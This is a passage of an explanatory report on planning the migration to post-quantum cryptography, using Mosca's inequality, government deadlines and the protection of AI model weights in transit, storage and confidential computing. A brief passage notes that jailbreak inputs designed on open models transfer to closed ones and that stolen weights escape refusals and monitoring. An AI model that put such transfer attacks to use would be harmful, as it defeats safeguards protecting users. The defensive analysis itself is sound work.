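The width of each range of dates matters as much as the dates. The range for 2048-bit RSA is ten years because people broadly agree on what would break it but disagree about when. The range for ML-KEM and ML-DSA is more than 25 years because nobody knows whether a practical attack exists. A wide range is a reason to avoid relying on a single family of algorithms in anything that will be hard to change.

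Which date to use depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone encrypting model weights should plan by the early date, since nobody can recall a copy that an attacker has recorded. The early date is also the one to use for the robot's public key. Of the signature algorithms in the table, only the hash-based ones have an early date later than 2042. A company deciding when to replace the certificates on an ordinary website can use a date nearer the middle of the range, provided that it can switch algorithms within weeks if a break starts to look likely sooner than expected.

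Several events would justify changing the dates immediately. If Anthropic, OpenAI or a government names the affected algorithms, the range for elliptic curves and perhaps RSA will narrow sharply, toward either earlier or later dates. NIST's revised retirement dates will indicate how an agency with more information judges the older standards. A published lattice attack that needs less computation than the older ones at size 256 would bring forward the early date for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even if it remained impractical. A quantum computer that kept a hundred logical qubits working throughout a long calculation would bring forward the early date for RSA and answer much of Gutmann and Neuhaus's objections.

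## Comparing the time a system needs with the time its protection has

Whether an organisation has a problem depends on when its encryption algorithm might break, how long its information must stay secret, and how long it will need to replace the encryption. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, combined these times in a short test for secrets, but signatures need a different test.

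### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, compares three periods, all starting today. The secrecy period is x, the migration time is y, and z is the time until somebody has a working attack. If x + y is greater than z, some information will become readable while it still has to be secret. Mosca had presented the idea at a workshop two years earlier as a "theorem" (his quotation marks), with the conclusion that one should worry. Moody and colleagues still use the name in the 2024 draft of NIST's transition report.

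The inequality follows from the order of events on a timeline.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Year 0 | Today. The organisation uses the old encryption. |
| Year y | Migration ends. The last message under the old encryption goes out. |
| Year z | The attack works. Anyone who recorded old messages can read them. |
| Year y + x | The last old message no longer needs to be secret. |

If migration has ended by year z, and year z comes before year y + x, anyone who recorded the last message sent under the old protection can read it too early, by a gap of x + y − z years.

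Some earlier messages stop being sensitive before year z, so the attack does not expose them. A message sent in year t must stay secret until year t + x, so the attack exposes it only if t + x is later than z, which means t is later than z − x. Messages sent after year y use the new encryption. The exposed traffic is therefore everything sent between year z − x and year y, which is again a span of x + y − z years.

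If the secrecy period is longer than z, the stretch begins before today, and even an immediate migration cannot protect the traffic in it that has already been sent. If migration takes longer than z, the organisation will still be sending messages under broken encryption when the attack arrives, and an attacker can read those at once.

Mosca was thinking mainly of quantum computers, but the same arithmetic applies to any attack. If the AI companies' undisclosed findings weaken an algorithm enough, its z will end before anyone builds a large quantum computer.

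### A ten-year secret and a three-year secret

The inputs in the following examples are illustrative. At the start of 2027, an AI company uses an older public-key exchange to protect the model weights it sends between its data centres. The weights must stay secret for ten years, replacing the exchange everywhere will take four, and an attack on it will become possible in nine. So x = 10, y = 4 and z = 9, and the gap is 10 + 4 − 9 = 5 years. The exposed period runs from the start of 2026 (year −1) until migration ends at the start of 2031 (year 4).

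| Weights sent at the start of | Must stay secret until | Readable from | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2035 | 2036 | None |
| 2026 | 2036 | 2036 | None |
| 2027 | 2037 | 2036 | 1 |
| 2029 | 2039 | 2036 | 3 |
| 2031, just before the switch | 2041 | 2036 | 5 |

The company can still eliminate up to four of the five exposed years by migrating faster. If it finished in two years, the gap would shrink to three years. If it could switch everything tomorrow, the gap would still be one year, because the 2026 transfers have already happened. If it waits until 2028 to start and still needs four years, it will finish in 2032 and the gap will grow to six years.

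The same company also exchanges business plans with a supplier. These plans have to stay secret for only three years, and the connection is simple enough to replace in two. With x = 3, y = 2 and z still 9, x + y is 5, which is less than z, so there is no gap. The company sends the last plan under the old encryption at the start of 2029, and that plan stops being sensitive in 2032, four years before the attack. If the estimate of z is right, the company could start this migration four years late without exposing anything.

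Four years is optimistic for a large organisation. Moody and colleagues write that past cryptographic migrations took more than a decade and that this one, being more complex, will probably take at least as long. With y = 10 and z = 9, there is a gap even for information that needs to be secret for only a day. It is also easy to misjudge y, because it ends only when the last connection carrying the information has stopped using the old exchange, which may be years after the company's main systems have switched.

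### Signatures need a different test

An update's signature only has to be secure when a device checks it, so the secrecy period x doesn't apply. If the last verifier stops accepting the old algorithm v years from now, and an attack becomes possible z years from now, the system is safe from later forgery when v is smaller than z. Otherwise, a forger has v − z years to forge signatures under the old algorithm.

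The signer can change algorithms long before v. Suppose a maker begins signing with ML-DSA in 2029 and by 2031 has configured 98% of its 100,000 machines to reject the old signatures. The other 2,000 are in warehouses or have no network connection, so they will still accept forged updates after the break.

The calculation is simplest for a vehicle whose verification key nobody can change, because v is its remaining service life. Suppose, again for illustration, that a vehicle built at the start of 2026 has 15 years of service ahead of it, and that an attack on its signature algorithm works from the start of 2035.

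| Event | Year |
|---|---|
| Maker fixes the key in the vehicle | 2026 |
| Attack works | 2035 |
| Vehicle leaves service | 2041 |
| Exposed years | 6 |

Mosca's inequality would not reveal this problem. The maker's updates are not secret, so x is zero, and the maker might need only two years to replace its own signing equipment. That total of two years is less than nine, so the inequality shows no gap, even though the vehicle will accept forged updates for six years.

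Makers also tend to use the same chip for several years of production. If this one goes into new vehicles until the start of 2030, the last of them will be on the road until 2045 and exposed for its final ten years. A maker should therefore measure the time it needs protection from the last unit it expects to sell. By the previous section's estimates, a hash-based signature would protect even that unit for its whole life.

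### When the date of the break is a range

Nobody knows z, and putting a single best guess into the inequality can hide most of the risk. In a 2015 paper, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break 2048-bit RSA by 2026 and a one-in-two chance by 2031. With 2026 almost over, there is no public sign of such a break. That doesn't refute his forecast, which made a break by then unlikely, but it does show why a plan should not depend on one date.

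The table below applies four possible dates to the company's secrets. The chances are invented, but they roughly match the range the previous section gave for 2048-bit RSA. Each entry shows how many years of traffic would be exposed, still assuming that today is the start of 2027.

| Attack works from | Chance | Ten-year secret, four-year migration | Ten-year secret, two-year migration | Three-year secret, two-year migration |
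|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| 2036 | 20% | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2040 | 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2050 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chance of any gap** | | **50%** | **30%** | **10%** |
| **Average exposure** | | **2.3 years** | **1.5 years** | **0.2 years** |

The average is the sum of each number of years multiplied by its chance. For the first column of secrets, that is 11 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.3 years.

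The ten-year secrets need protection until 2041, and there is an even chance that the break will come before then. A planner who used only the average date of the break in this table, about 2043, would wrongly conclude that these secrets are safe. The late dates pull the average up, but a break that comes nine years after the secrets stop needing protection does not offset the harm from an early one.

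The table also shows that finishing in two years rather than four lowers the chance of a gap from 50% to 30%. Management can compare that reduction with the cost of the faster project. The business plans looked safe when z was fixed at nine years, but they now have a 10% chance of exposure. A company that can accept that risk may leave them until later.

The same method works for signatures. The vehicle also needs protection until 2041, so if the chances in the table apply to its key, the vehicle has an even chance of outlasting its protection, and its average exposure is also 2.3 years.

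An organisation that doesn't want to use a whole table can choose the level of risk it will tolerate and use the matching date. If it will accept at most a one-in-ten chance of exposure, it should use the early date from the previous section as z.

### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality is only as reliable as its three inputs, all of which are uncertain. Owners seldom know exactly when a secret will stop mattering. Attackers hide their successes, so z may already have passed without anyone else knowing. The value of z also depends on the attacker, since an intelligence service may be able to afford an attack years before a criminal can. A shop and an AI laboratory using the same algorithm can therefore need different values of z if they face different attackers.

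A gap in years does not measure harm either. With the same inputs, it would be five years for a canteen's menus as well as for model weights. The harm depends on whether somebody recorded the traffic, what they could do with it and how quickly it loses value. Weights that become readable a year too early might be nearly worthless by then, while a list of informants would still put people in danger. An organisation has to judge the harm separately and should not rank its systems by the gap alone.

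Mosca's inequality also assumes that everything sent after migration is safe, although the replacement may fail too. The previous section gave 2035 as the early date for a break of ML-KEM. Suppose the AI company moves to ML-KEM alone in 2031 and then sends weights that must stay secret until 2041. A break in 2035 would expose them six years too early.

The company needs to repeat the test with ML-KEM as the old algorithm, asking how long ML-KEM will last and how quickly the company could replace it. If the system can change algorithms in months, the migration time y will be much smaller the next time. For secrets that cannot wait for another migration, a hybrid of algorithms from different mathematical families lowers the chance that the protection fails.

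### What NIST's dates mean

Most organisations will start from an official deadline rather than their own estimate of z. Other timetables refer to NIST's deadlines most often. Moody and colleagues define the four labels that NIST gives to an algorithm.

| Label | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Use in line with NIST's guidance |
| Deprecated | Continued use at some security risk, which the owner of the data must examine and decide whether to accept |
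| Disallowed | No further use for the stated purpose |
| Legacy use | Only the processing of already protected information, such as decrypting an old file or checking an old signature |

None of these labels means that somebody can break the algorithm. Owners can decide whether to keep using a "deprecated" algorithm, so a supplier can correctly state in 2033 that its product uses an algorithm NIST still permits.

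The final edition of NIST's transition report, which Moody and colleagues published on 27 October 2026, deprecates the older public-key algorithms after 2030 and disallows them after 2035. The five-year gap is meant to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

The 2024 draft had the same two dates but applied the first more narrowly. After 2030, it would have deprecated only 112-bit security, the weakest approved level, which includes 2048-bit RSA. Stronger options, such as 3072-bit RSA and the common elliptic curve P-256, would have remained acceptable until 2035. As Ivezic points out, the final report drops that distinction, so moving to a longer RSA key no longer gains five more years of full approval. Ivezic adds that the final text confirms a way for products with hybrid key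 exchange to pass the government's testing programme.

For 2048-bit RSA, however, both editions are more lenient than NIST's older plan, which would have disallowed the 112-bit security level from 1 January 2031. Moody and colleagues explained in the draft that organisations would be migrating to post-quantum algorithms in those years anyway. A ban would have forced some of them to migrate twice, first to larger RSA keys and then to post-quantum ones.

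The report is guidance, and it binds US civilian agencies mainly because the White House has told them to follow it. A private company can use it for planning but has no legal duty to meet its dates. NIST plans to make those dates earlier and wants organisations to prioritise high-risk and critical systems.

### Deadlines for US government systems

The most specific American deadlines come from the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. It covers "high value assets", which are information and systems that agencies have designated as especially important, and "high impact" systems, where a failure of secrecy, integrity or availability would do severe damage. Agencies must use post-quantum key exchange in these systems by 31 December 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The order excludes national security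 systems and sets no deadline for the rest of the civilian government.

That date is in a memorandum the White House budget office issued two days later, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). It sets 2035 as the date to finish migrating the remaining systems, depending on their risk and on what suppliers can offer by then. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October 2026, to submit their plans, which must be consistent with NIST's transition report.

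Only the most sensitive systems have a firm 2030 deadline, and it covers only key exchange. The press has sometimes oversimplified this, as when Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the federal deadline for completing the transition from 2035 to 2030. That claim has some basis, since a 2022 presidential memorandum set the goal of mitigating as much quantum risk as feasible by 2035, and Vought uses nearly the same words with the date changed to the end of 2030.

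Federal contractors may soon have a deadline too. The order gives the council that writes federal purchasing rules until 19 December 2026 to propose requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. The requirement would take effect only if the council adopts it, and an AI company that sells to the government would then need to check whether the final rule covers it.

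National security systems, which include classified and many military networks, follow the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). Otto reports that new acquisitions for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post Quantum Cryptography*, this requirement comes from a policy of the committee that governs these systems, while the 2035 deadline for all of them to be quantum-resistant comes from the 2022 presidential memorandum. Between those dates, the NSA's timetable requires operators to phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms by the end of 2030. Use of the algorithms becomes mandatory by the end of 2031, except where the NSA allows otherwise.

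When the NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in 2022, it also asked suppliers to begin changing the signatures on software and firmware immediately and to use only the new ones by 2030. The civilian order puts key exchange first and signatures a year later, which suits web servers better than equipment with fixed keys.

### The European Union, Britain and Australia

The EU's dates come from a roadmap that its member states published in June 2025 through their joint cybersecurity group. Each country should take the first steps, including making a national plan, by the end of 2026. High-risk uses should migrate by the end of 2030, and medium-risk uses by the end of 2035, along with as many low-risk uses as feasible. The roadmap is a recommendation and places no direct duty on companies, though national governments and regulators can turn its dates into requirements.

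Britain's NCSC published its timetable in March 2025. Organisations should find out where they use vulnerable cryptography and plan their migration by 2028, complete their highest-priority migrations by 2031, and finish by 2035. This is also guidance, written mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. Otto reports that after the American warnings of December 2026, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne urged those with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

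Australia has the earliest final date. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to have a transition plan by the end of 2026, start the transition with their most important systems by the end of 2028, and stop using the older public-key algorithms by the end of 2030. Federal government bodies apply the directorate's security manual under the government's protective security policy, but for most private companies the manual is advice.

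| Timetable | Who has to follow it | Earlier date | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House order | US civilian agencies, for their most sensitive systems | End of 2030 for key exchange | End of 2031 for signatures |
| Vought memorandum | US civilian agencies | End of 2030 for priority systems | 2035 |
| Moody and colleagues, final report | US civilian agencies, through the memorandum | Deprecated after 2030 | Disallowed after 2035 |
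| CNSA 2.0 | Operators and suppliers of US national security systems | 1 January 2027 for new purchases | 2035 |
| EU roadmap | Nobody directly | End of 2030 for high-risk uses | End of 2035 where feasible |
| British guidance | Nobody directly | 2031 for the highest priorities | 2035 |
| Australian manual | Federal government bodies | End of 2028 to have begun | End of 2030 |

Ivezic (2026), in *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, follows migration dates in 24 jurisdictions and notes that regulators keep setting earlier ones. A company that operates in several countries will often find it simplest to work to the earliest date that applies to it.

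### Meeting a deadline can still leave a gap

An official deadline limits y but not x, which differs from one secret to the next. If an organisation stops using RSA key exchange exactly on time, on 31 December 2030, a three-year secret sent that day needs protection until the end of 2033. On the illustrative chances used above, the risk that RSA will have failed by then is 10%. For a ten-year secret, which needs protection until the end of 2040, the risk is 50%. If the organisation waits for the 2035 date instead, the risk for a three-year secret sent then rises to 30%, and a ten-year secret needs protection until the end of 2045.

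The American memorandum makes some allowance for this. Besides the systems named in the order, Vought asks agencies to prioritize those holding data they expect to be sensitive in 2030. This is a rough version of Mosca's test, with 2030 as the year of the attack, but it treats a secret that expires in 2031 the same as one that must last until 2050.

Agencies may also miss the official dates. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that none of the 24 large agencies it reviewed had fully carried out three basic preparatory practices. EconoTimes reports that several lacked expertise, a complete inventory or a way to fund the work. A planner who depends on a government system should therefore add some years to the official date before using it as y.

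A deadline for replacing signatures helps only if it applies to the device that verifies them. The vehicle built in 2026 could have a private owner who is not bound by any of these timetables, and it would then keep accepting the old signatures until 2041. The memorandum directs agencies that own such machines to identify systems that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and prioritize replacing or retiring them. Purchasing rules can prevent the problem because they take effect before the maker has fixed the key. The CNSA 2.0 rule will apply to national security equipment from January 2027, and Vought tells civilian agencies to ask for post-quantum support in product categories where it is already available. Other buyers have to put the requirement into their own contracts.

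## Protecting model weights from later decryption

After training, a developer repeatedly copies a model's weights to storage, to other data centres and to the machines that answer users' requests, and the decryption key has to be delivered each time. On the estimates given earlier, AES-256 should keep the encrypted file safe until after 2050, so the risk of later decryption comes almost entirely from how the 32-byte AES key is sent.

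### The path of a weight file

By 2024, the weights of some leading models had reached one terabyte, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report published that year by the American research institute RAND. The GPUs in a training cluster hold the weights in readable form because they have to compute with them, and many clusters also pass the weights from chip to chip without encryption. Someone who taps a cable in one of those clusters can read the weights immediately, without having to decrypt them later. Training clusters periodically save a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights from which training can resume after a crash.

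The storage system encrypts each checkpoint with a separate AES-256 key, called a data key. It stores the data key beside the file, encrypted under a second key that stays inside a *key management service*, a guarded system that holds keys and uses them on request. Encrypting one key with another to store or send it is called *key wrapping*. If the second key is also an AES key, a thief who copies the file and the wrapped data key still has to break AES. Some systems instead wrap the data key under an RSA or elliptic-curve public key. This is convenient for backups because the machine that makes them needs no secret of its own, but a thief can keep the file and the wrapped key and decrypt them once someone can break the public-key algorithm.

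When the weights file moves to another data centre, the two ends usually agree on a connection key through an elliptic-curve exchange. The file may also be encrypted under its own data key, so an eavesdropper who later breaks the connection would still face another layer of AES. That layer helps only if the data key was sent more securely than the file. Often the receiving site fetches the data key over a similar elliptic-curve connection, so an eavesdropper can record both connections and break them later.

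Finally, a serving machine requests the data key from the key management service. If the owner of the weights doesn't trust the machine's operator, the machine's chip first sends an attestation and a temporary public key, and the service returns the data key encrypted under that public key. If the temporary key uses RSA or an elliptic curve, an eavesdropper who already has the terabyte of encrypted weights needs only this reply, a few hundred bytes long, to decrypt them once that key can be broken.

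| Step | What encrypts the weights | How the key arrives | Could someone read a stored copy later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Often nothing | No key needed | A thief can read it immediately |
| Storage | AES-256 | Wrapped under another AES key | Only if a key leaks |
| Backup | AES-256 | Wrapped under an RSA or elliptic-curve key | Yes, once that algorithm fails |
| Transfer between data centres | AES-256 | Elliptic-curve exchange | Yes, once elliptic curves fail |
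| Transfer between data centres | AES-256 | Hybrid exchange with ML-KEM | Only if both algorithms fail |
| Loading onto a serving machine | AES-256 until the weights reach memory | Wrapped under the machine's temporary public key | Yes, if that key uses RSA or an elliptic curve |

The owner of an encrypted copy can find its security lifetime by tracing how each key was protected. A data key decrypts the file, a wrapping key decrypts the data key, and the wrapping key itself had to be delivered to the service. A company might find that AES protects everything it stores today, but that an employee uploaded the master key in 2024 encrypted with a 2048-bit RSA key. Anyone who recorded that upload and can later break both RSA and the connection's encryption can decrypt every file protected by the master key.

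### How long weights must stay secret

A model loses its commercial value quickly. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by roughly a year. In October 2025 it put the average gap at about three months. These figures come from benchmarks and compare only released models, so they understate the lead of a company that hasn't released its strongest model.

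Developers also withdraw models soon after release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after launch. In August 2025, xAI went further and published the weights of Grok 2, a year after the model's release. If lost sales were the only concern, one or two years of secrecy would usually be enough.

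Retiring a model does not delete its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could make old models available again. A company that keeps such an archive has to go on protecting it, and each time it moves the weights to new storage, someone might record the transfer. Whether the weights must stay secret for decades depends on what else a thief could do with them, not simply on how long the company keeps them.

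Dangerous capabilities are one reason to protect weights for longer. A developer's own service can refuse requests and watch for misuse, but someone who holds the weights can run the model without either control. RAND considers the remaining barrier to misuse low. Progress in open models limits the harm, because if anyone can download an equally capable model in 2030, decrypting the old weights in 2034 adds little. Open models probably catch up on most abilities within a year or two. They could take much longer on some, such as helping with biological weapons, if developers remove that knowledge from the models they publish or governments restrict publication.

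Models can also memorise personal data. A team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted more than 600 memorised passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Most of that text was already public on the web. A hospital that trains a model on its patients' records has a harder problem, because a diagnosis can still embarrass or harm someone 40 years later, even if newer models have replaced the one trained on it.

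Old weights may also help an attacker against newer models. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere showed that inputs designed on open models to defeat their safeguards also worked on several closed models. Stolen weights from a closely related model should be more useful than those of an unrelated open model, particularly if the developer built its current model by training the old one further. They remain useful in this way until the last related model leaves service.

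The periods below are rough judgements, counted from encryption at the start of 2027.

| What a thief would gain | Secrecy period | Secret until |
|---|---|---|
| A competing product | 2 years | 2029 |
| Help in attacking related models | 5 years | 2032 |
| Dangerous capabilities that open models lack | 10 years | 2037 |
| Memorised medical or other intimate data | 40 years | 2067 |

The early date for a break of 2048-bit RSA in the earlier estimates was 2030, so an RSA exchange would just about cover the two-year secret. The 256-bit elliptic curves that most connections use would not, since their early date is now. ML-KEM, with an early date of 2035, covers the first two rows but falls two years short of the third. For the last row, only symmetric encryption comes close to lasting long enough, and a hospital would do better to remove names and other identifying details before training.

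### Whether anyone is recording weights

Intelligence agencies record encrypted traffic and tap the links between data centres. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described how American and British agencies copied traffic from private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Much of that traffic was unencrypted, and both companies then began encrypting it. Leaked NSA rules from 2009 also let the agency keep encrypted communications for as long as they were useful for codebreaking.

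Official warnings about harvest now, decrypt later have become firmer. In 2023 the NSA, CISA and NIST warned that attackers could target sensitive information this way, according to CSIAC, a US Defense Department information service. The NSA stressed the danger to information with "long-term secrecy requirements". By December 2026, the NSA was describing the collection as already under way. It did not say who was collecting the data, whose data it was, or how much they had stored, and the warning as Sabin reported it did not mention model weights.

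There is no public case of someone recording model weights in encrypted form. The known leaks came from people with legitimate access. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Companies that sell encryption products often name model weights as a target for harvesting, but they are describing why an attacker would want the weights and have not identified a victim.

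The lack of known cases is weak evidence either way, because recording encrypted traffic leaves no trace at the victim's end and whoever holds a recording probably cannot read it yet. The general practice of recording traffic to decrypt later is well documented, and the weights of leading models are a natural target for the agencies that do it. A developer should therefore assume that a state might record its transfers, without claiming that one has.

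### What recording costs, and whether theft is easier

Keeping a copy of one weight file costs very little. If a terabyte of disk space costs $20, an attacker could store 50 versions of the model for $1,000. Recording everything on a busy link is far more expensive. A full 400-gigabit-per-second link carries about 4.3 million gigabytes a day. Storing a year of that traffic would take nearly 1.6 million terabytes and cost about $32 million at the same price, not including the cost of recording equipment and getting access to the cable.

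That rules out most criminals but not the attackers that leading developers fear. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker also wouldn't need to keep everything, because a steady transfer of a terabyte between two known sites stands out by its size even when encrypted.

The information used to build a model takes even less storage to record. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind advanced models are scattered across source code, documents and messages, and that a brief conversation can convey some of them. A year of a research team's encrypted messages might fit on a single disk. A developer that protects its weight transfers but leaves staff chat on an elliptic-curve key exchange could reveal how to build its next model.

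A stronger objection to worrying about later decryption is that an attacker can steal the weights now. Someone who takes over an employee's account gets a readable file today, without waiting ten years for a quantum computer. RAND's 2024 report lists many such routes, including bribery, software flaws and forgotten copies such as old checkpoints and backups. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines and laptops. A company in that position should delete the laptop copies before it changes its key exchange.

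The objection weakens as a developer closes the easier routes. For companies that face leading state attackers, RAND recommends hardware that limits all data leaving the protected area to a small share of the weights' size each year, such as 5%. Stealing the whole terabyte at that rate would take 20 years. RAND warns against relying on the full size, because a quarter of the weights at a quarter of their usual precision might be enough for a thief, and stealing that much would take 15 months. Even so, the limit makes a quiet theft through an account much harder. It doesn't protect the weights during an authorised transfer to another data centre, when the entire file leaves the building.

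In practice, the main consideration is cost. A company can spend millions on guarding accounts and still be exposed to insiders, whereas changing the key exchange on its own links is a modest engineering project. It is also the one protection that nobody can add afterwards. A developer with poor account security should fix that first, but has little reason to delay the key exchange for years in the meantime.

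### What each remedy fixes

A hybrid key exchange protects transfers from the day the company switches it on. Depending on the version, an ML-KEM public key is 800 to 1,568 bytes and the ciphertext sent in reply is 768 to 1,568 bytes, according to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026). Even the largest version therefore adds about three kilobytes to a one-terabyte transfer. But the elliptic-curve half doesn't protect against a quantum computer, which leaves only ML-KEM, so a secret that must last ten years may need more protection.

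A company that owns both data centres can have staff carry the same random 256-bit key to each site and load it into the encryption equipment, which mixes it into every connection key. An eavesdropper then has to obtain the hand-delivered key as well as break the key exchange, and no advance in public-key cryptanalysis helps them obtain it. The two sites should still run the hybrid exchange, because if they relied on the fixed key alone and it leaked, an eavesdropper could decrypt every past recording. Delivering keys by hand is impractical for thousands of outside customers, but a developer may have only a dozen sites that receive full weights.

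*Symmetric key wrapping* protects stored files from later decryption. The company replaces any RSA or elliptic-curve wrapping with AES-256, so that the secrecy of a stolen backup no longer depends on a public-key algorithm. It must then deliver the first AES key safely and keep it secret, because anyone who obtains that key can decrypt every file it protects.

Unwrapping the old data key and wrapping it again under AES takes a fraction of a second because the terabyte of encrypted weights stays unchanged, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who already copied the RSA-wrapped key. Suppose an intruder copied that key in 2026 without getting the weights, and the company rewrapped the data key in 2028. In 2033 the intruder could steal the encrypted file, break RSA, recover the data key from the 2026 copy and open the file. If the company had instead encrypted the weights again under a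 new data key and deleted the old version, the 2026 copy would have been useless against the new file. Full re-encryption requires reading and writing the whole terabyte, which takes hours at most.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps against every kind of theft. A developer that sends a new version to 20 serving sites every month makes 240 transfers a year, and somebody could record any of them. Serving the model from five sites would cut that to 60. Users further away might wait slightly longer for an answer, and a fire or power cut at one site would disrupt more of the service.

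| Remedy | What it protects | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid key exchange | Transfers after the switch | Protect recordings made before it, or stop a thief with account access |
| Hand-delivered symmetric key | Transfers, even if all public-key algorithms fail | Serve many outside parties, or survive a leak of that key if used alone |
| Symmetric key wrapping | Stored files and backups | Protect files if the wrapping key leaks |
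| Full re-encryption | Files that someone steals after it | Change copies an attacker already holds |
| Fewer copies | Against recording, insiders and break-ins | Protect the copies that remain |

### Which services support ML-KEM

The large cloud providers have started to offer ML-KEM, but a provider that says it supports ML-KEM may mean one of several things. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* reports that Amazon has built ML-KEM into its key management service and that Microsoft includes post-quantum options in Windows 11 and Azure. Amazon uses ML-KEM to protect the connection over which a customer's program requests a key. The service already wrapped data keys with AES, so both the connection and the wrapping are protected if the customer's software negotiates the new exchange. In October 2025, Google began a preview of ML-KEM keys that customers can use for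 the wrapping itself.

Older methods can persist in less visible places. In 2025 all three companies still used RSA to encrypt master keys that customers uploaded. Azure's storage service also used RSA when customers chose to manage their own wrapping keys. A customer should ask each provider which algorithm protects the connection to the key service, which one wraps the data key, and which one protected the master key during import. The answers may have changed since 2025, and Sabin reports that in March 2026 Google brought its recommended migration deadline forward to 2029.

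A developer might keep unreleased weights in a private repository on a model-hosting site and download them with a Python program. The connection uses ML-KEM only if both the site and the program's cryptographic library offer it. OpenSSL, the most common such library, has done so by default only since version 3.5, released in April 2025. If either end lacks it, the connection normally falls back to elliptic-curve key exchange with no notice to the user. The developer can detect this by logging the algorithm negotiated for each transfer, and can then set its own software to refuse the older ones. Openly published weights don't need secrecy, but downloaders still want to know that nobody has altered them, which they can check with signatures.

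### Protecting weights while a machine uses them

All of these measures stop protecting the weights when the serving machine decrypts the file. *Confidential computing* tries to protect them after that. The processor keeps part of its memory encrypted and closed to all other software, including the machine owner's operating system. *TDXRay* (2026), a study of Intel's version, names Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that publicly rely on the technique to run models on private data.

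The weight owner still relies on the chip's attestation before releasing the data key. Anyone who extracts the secret that signs the attestation can make an unprotected machine appear protected and receive the weights immediately, without breaking any encryption. Researchers managed this several times in 2025 and 2026.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack on the newest server processors that they disclosed in 2025. With physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers also passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work without protection, which SecurityWeek explains was possible because Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor next to the GPU. Two other physical attacks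 from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on machines with an older type of memory.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software, which confidential computing is supposed to withstand. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) recovered the secret from which AMD's Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* that another team showed that a malicious cloud operator could read and change protected memory on AMD servers and forge their attestations.

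| Attack | What the attacker needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | Extracted Intel attestation keys, and passed Nvidia's check without protection |
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access to machines with older memory | Extracted secrets from protected memory |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | Control of the host | Extracted the root secret of AMD Milan processors |
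| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host | Read and changed protected memory, and forged attestations |

Chipmakers can do little about physical attacks on chips they have already sold. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory and concludes that a fix requires new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not correct the problem by updating the processor's internal code. Intel and AMD both regard attacks by someone with physical access as outside the protection they promise. AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws that Shen and Qin combined, and it published a notice in May 2026. However, updates cannot secure a chip whose root secret has already leaked, because whoever holds the secret can compute the attestation keys for every later firmware version.

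Confidential computing therefore still depends partly on physical security. A developer that runs its own guarded data centre is fairly well protected against someone tampering with a server's memory, but the risk is greater when weights go to a customer's building or a small hosting company. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation does not show where the machine is. An attacker could extract a key from a server in a garage and use it to pose as any genuine machine. The proposed remedy is to pair the chip's attestation with a statement, signed by the cloud provider, that the machine is in its data centre. An owner can also keep a list of individual processors in known locations and release keys only to those. Both methods require some trust in the operator, which confidential computing was meant to make unnecessary.

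The signature algorithm also has a security lifetime. AMD's chips sign attestations with the elliptic curve P-384, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). A server that runs for six years from 2027 will still be in use three years after the early date for a break of P-384. A buyer should ask whether the maker can add a post-quantum attestation key to chips already installed, and whether the reply that carries the data key can use ML-KEM. An attacker who forged an attestation in 2032 would obtain the weights as they are then, and one who had recorded a reply in 2027 could decrypt the copy sent that year.

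### What the weight-security levels require

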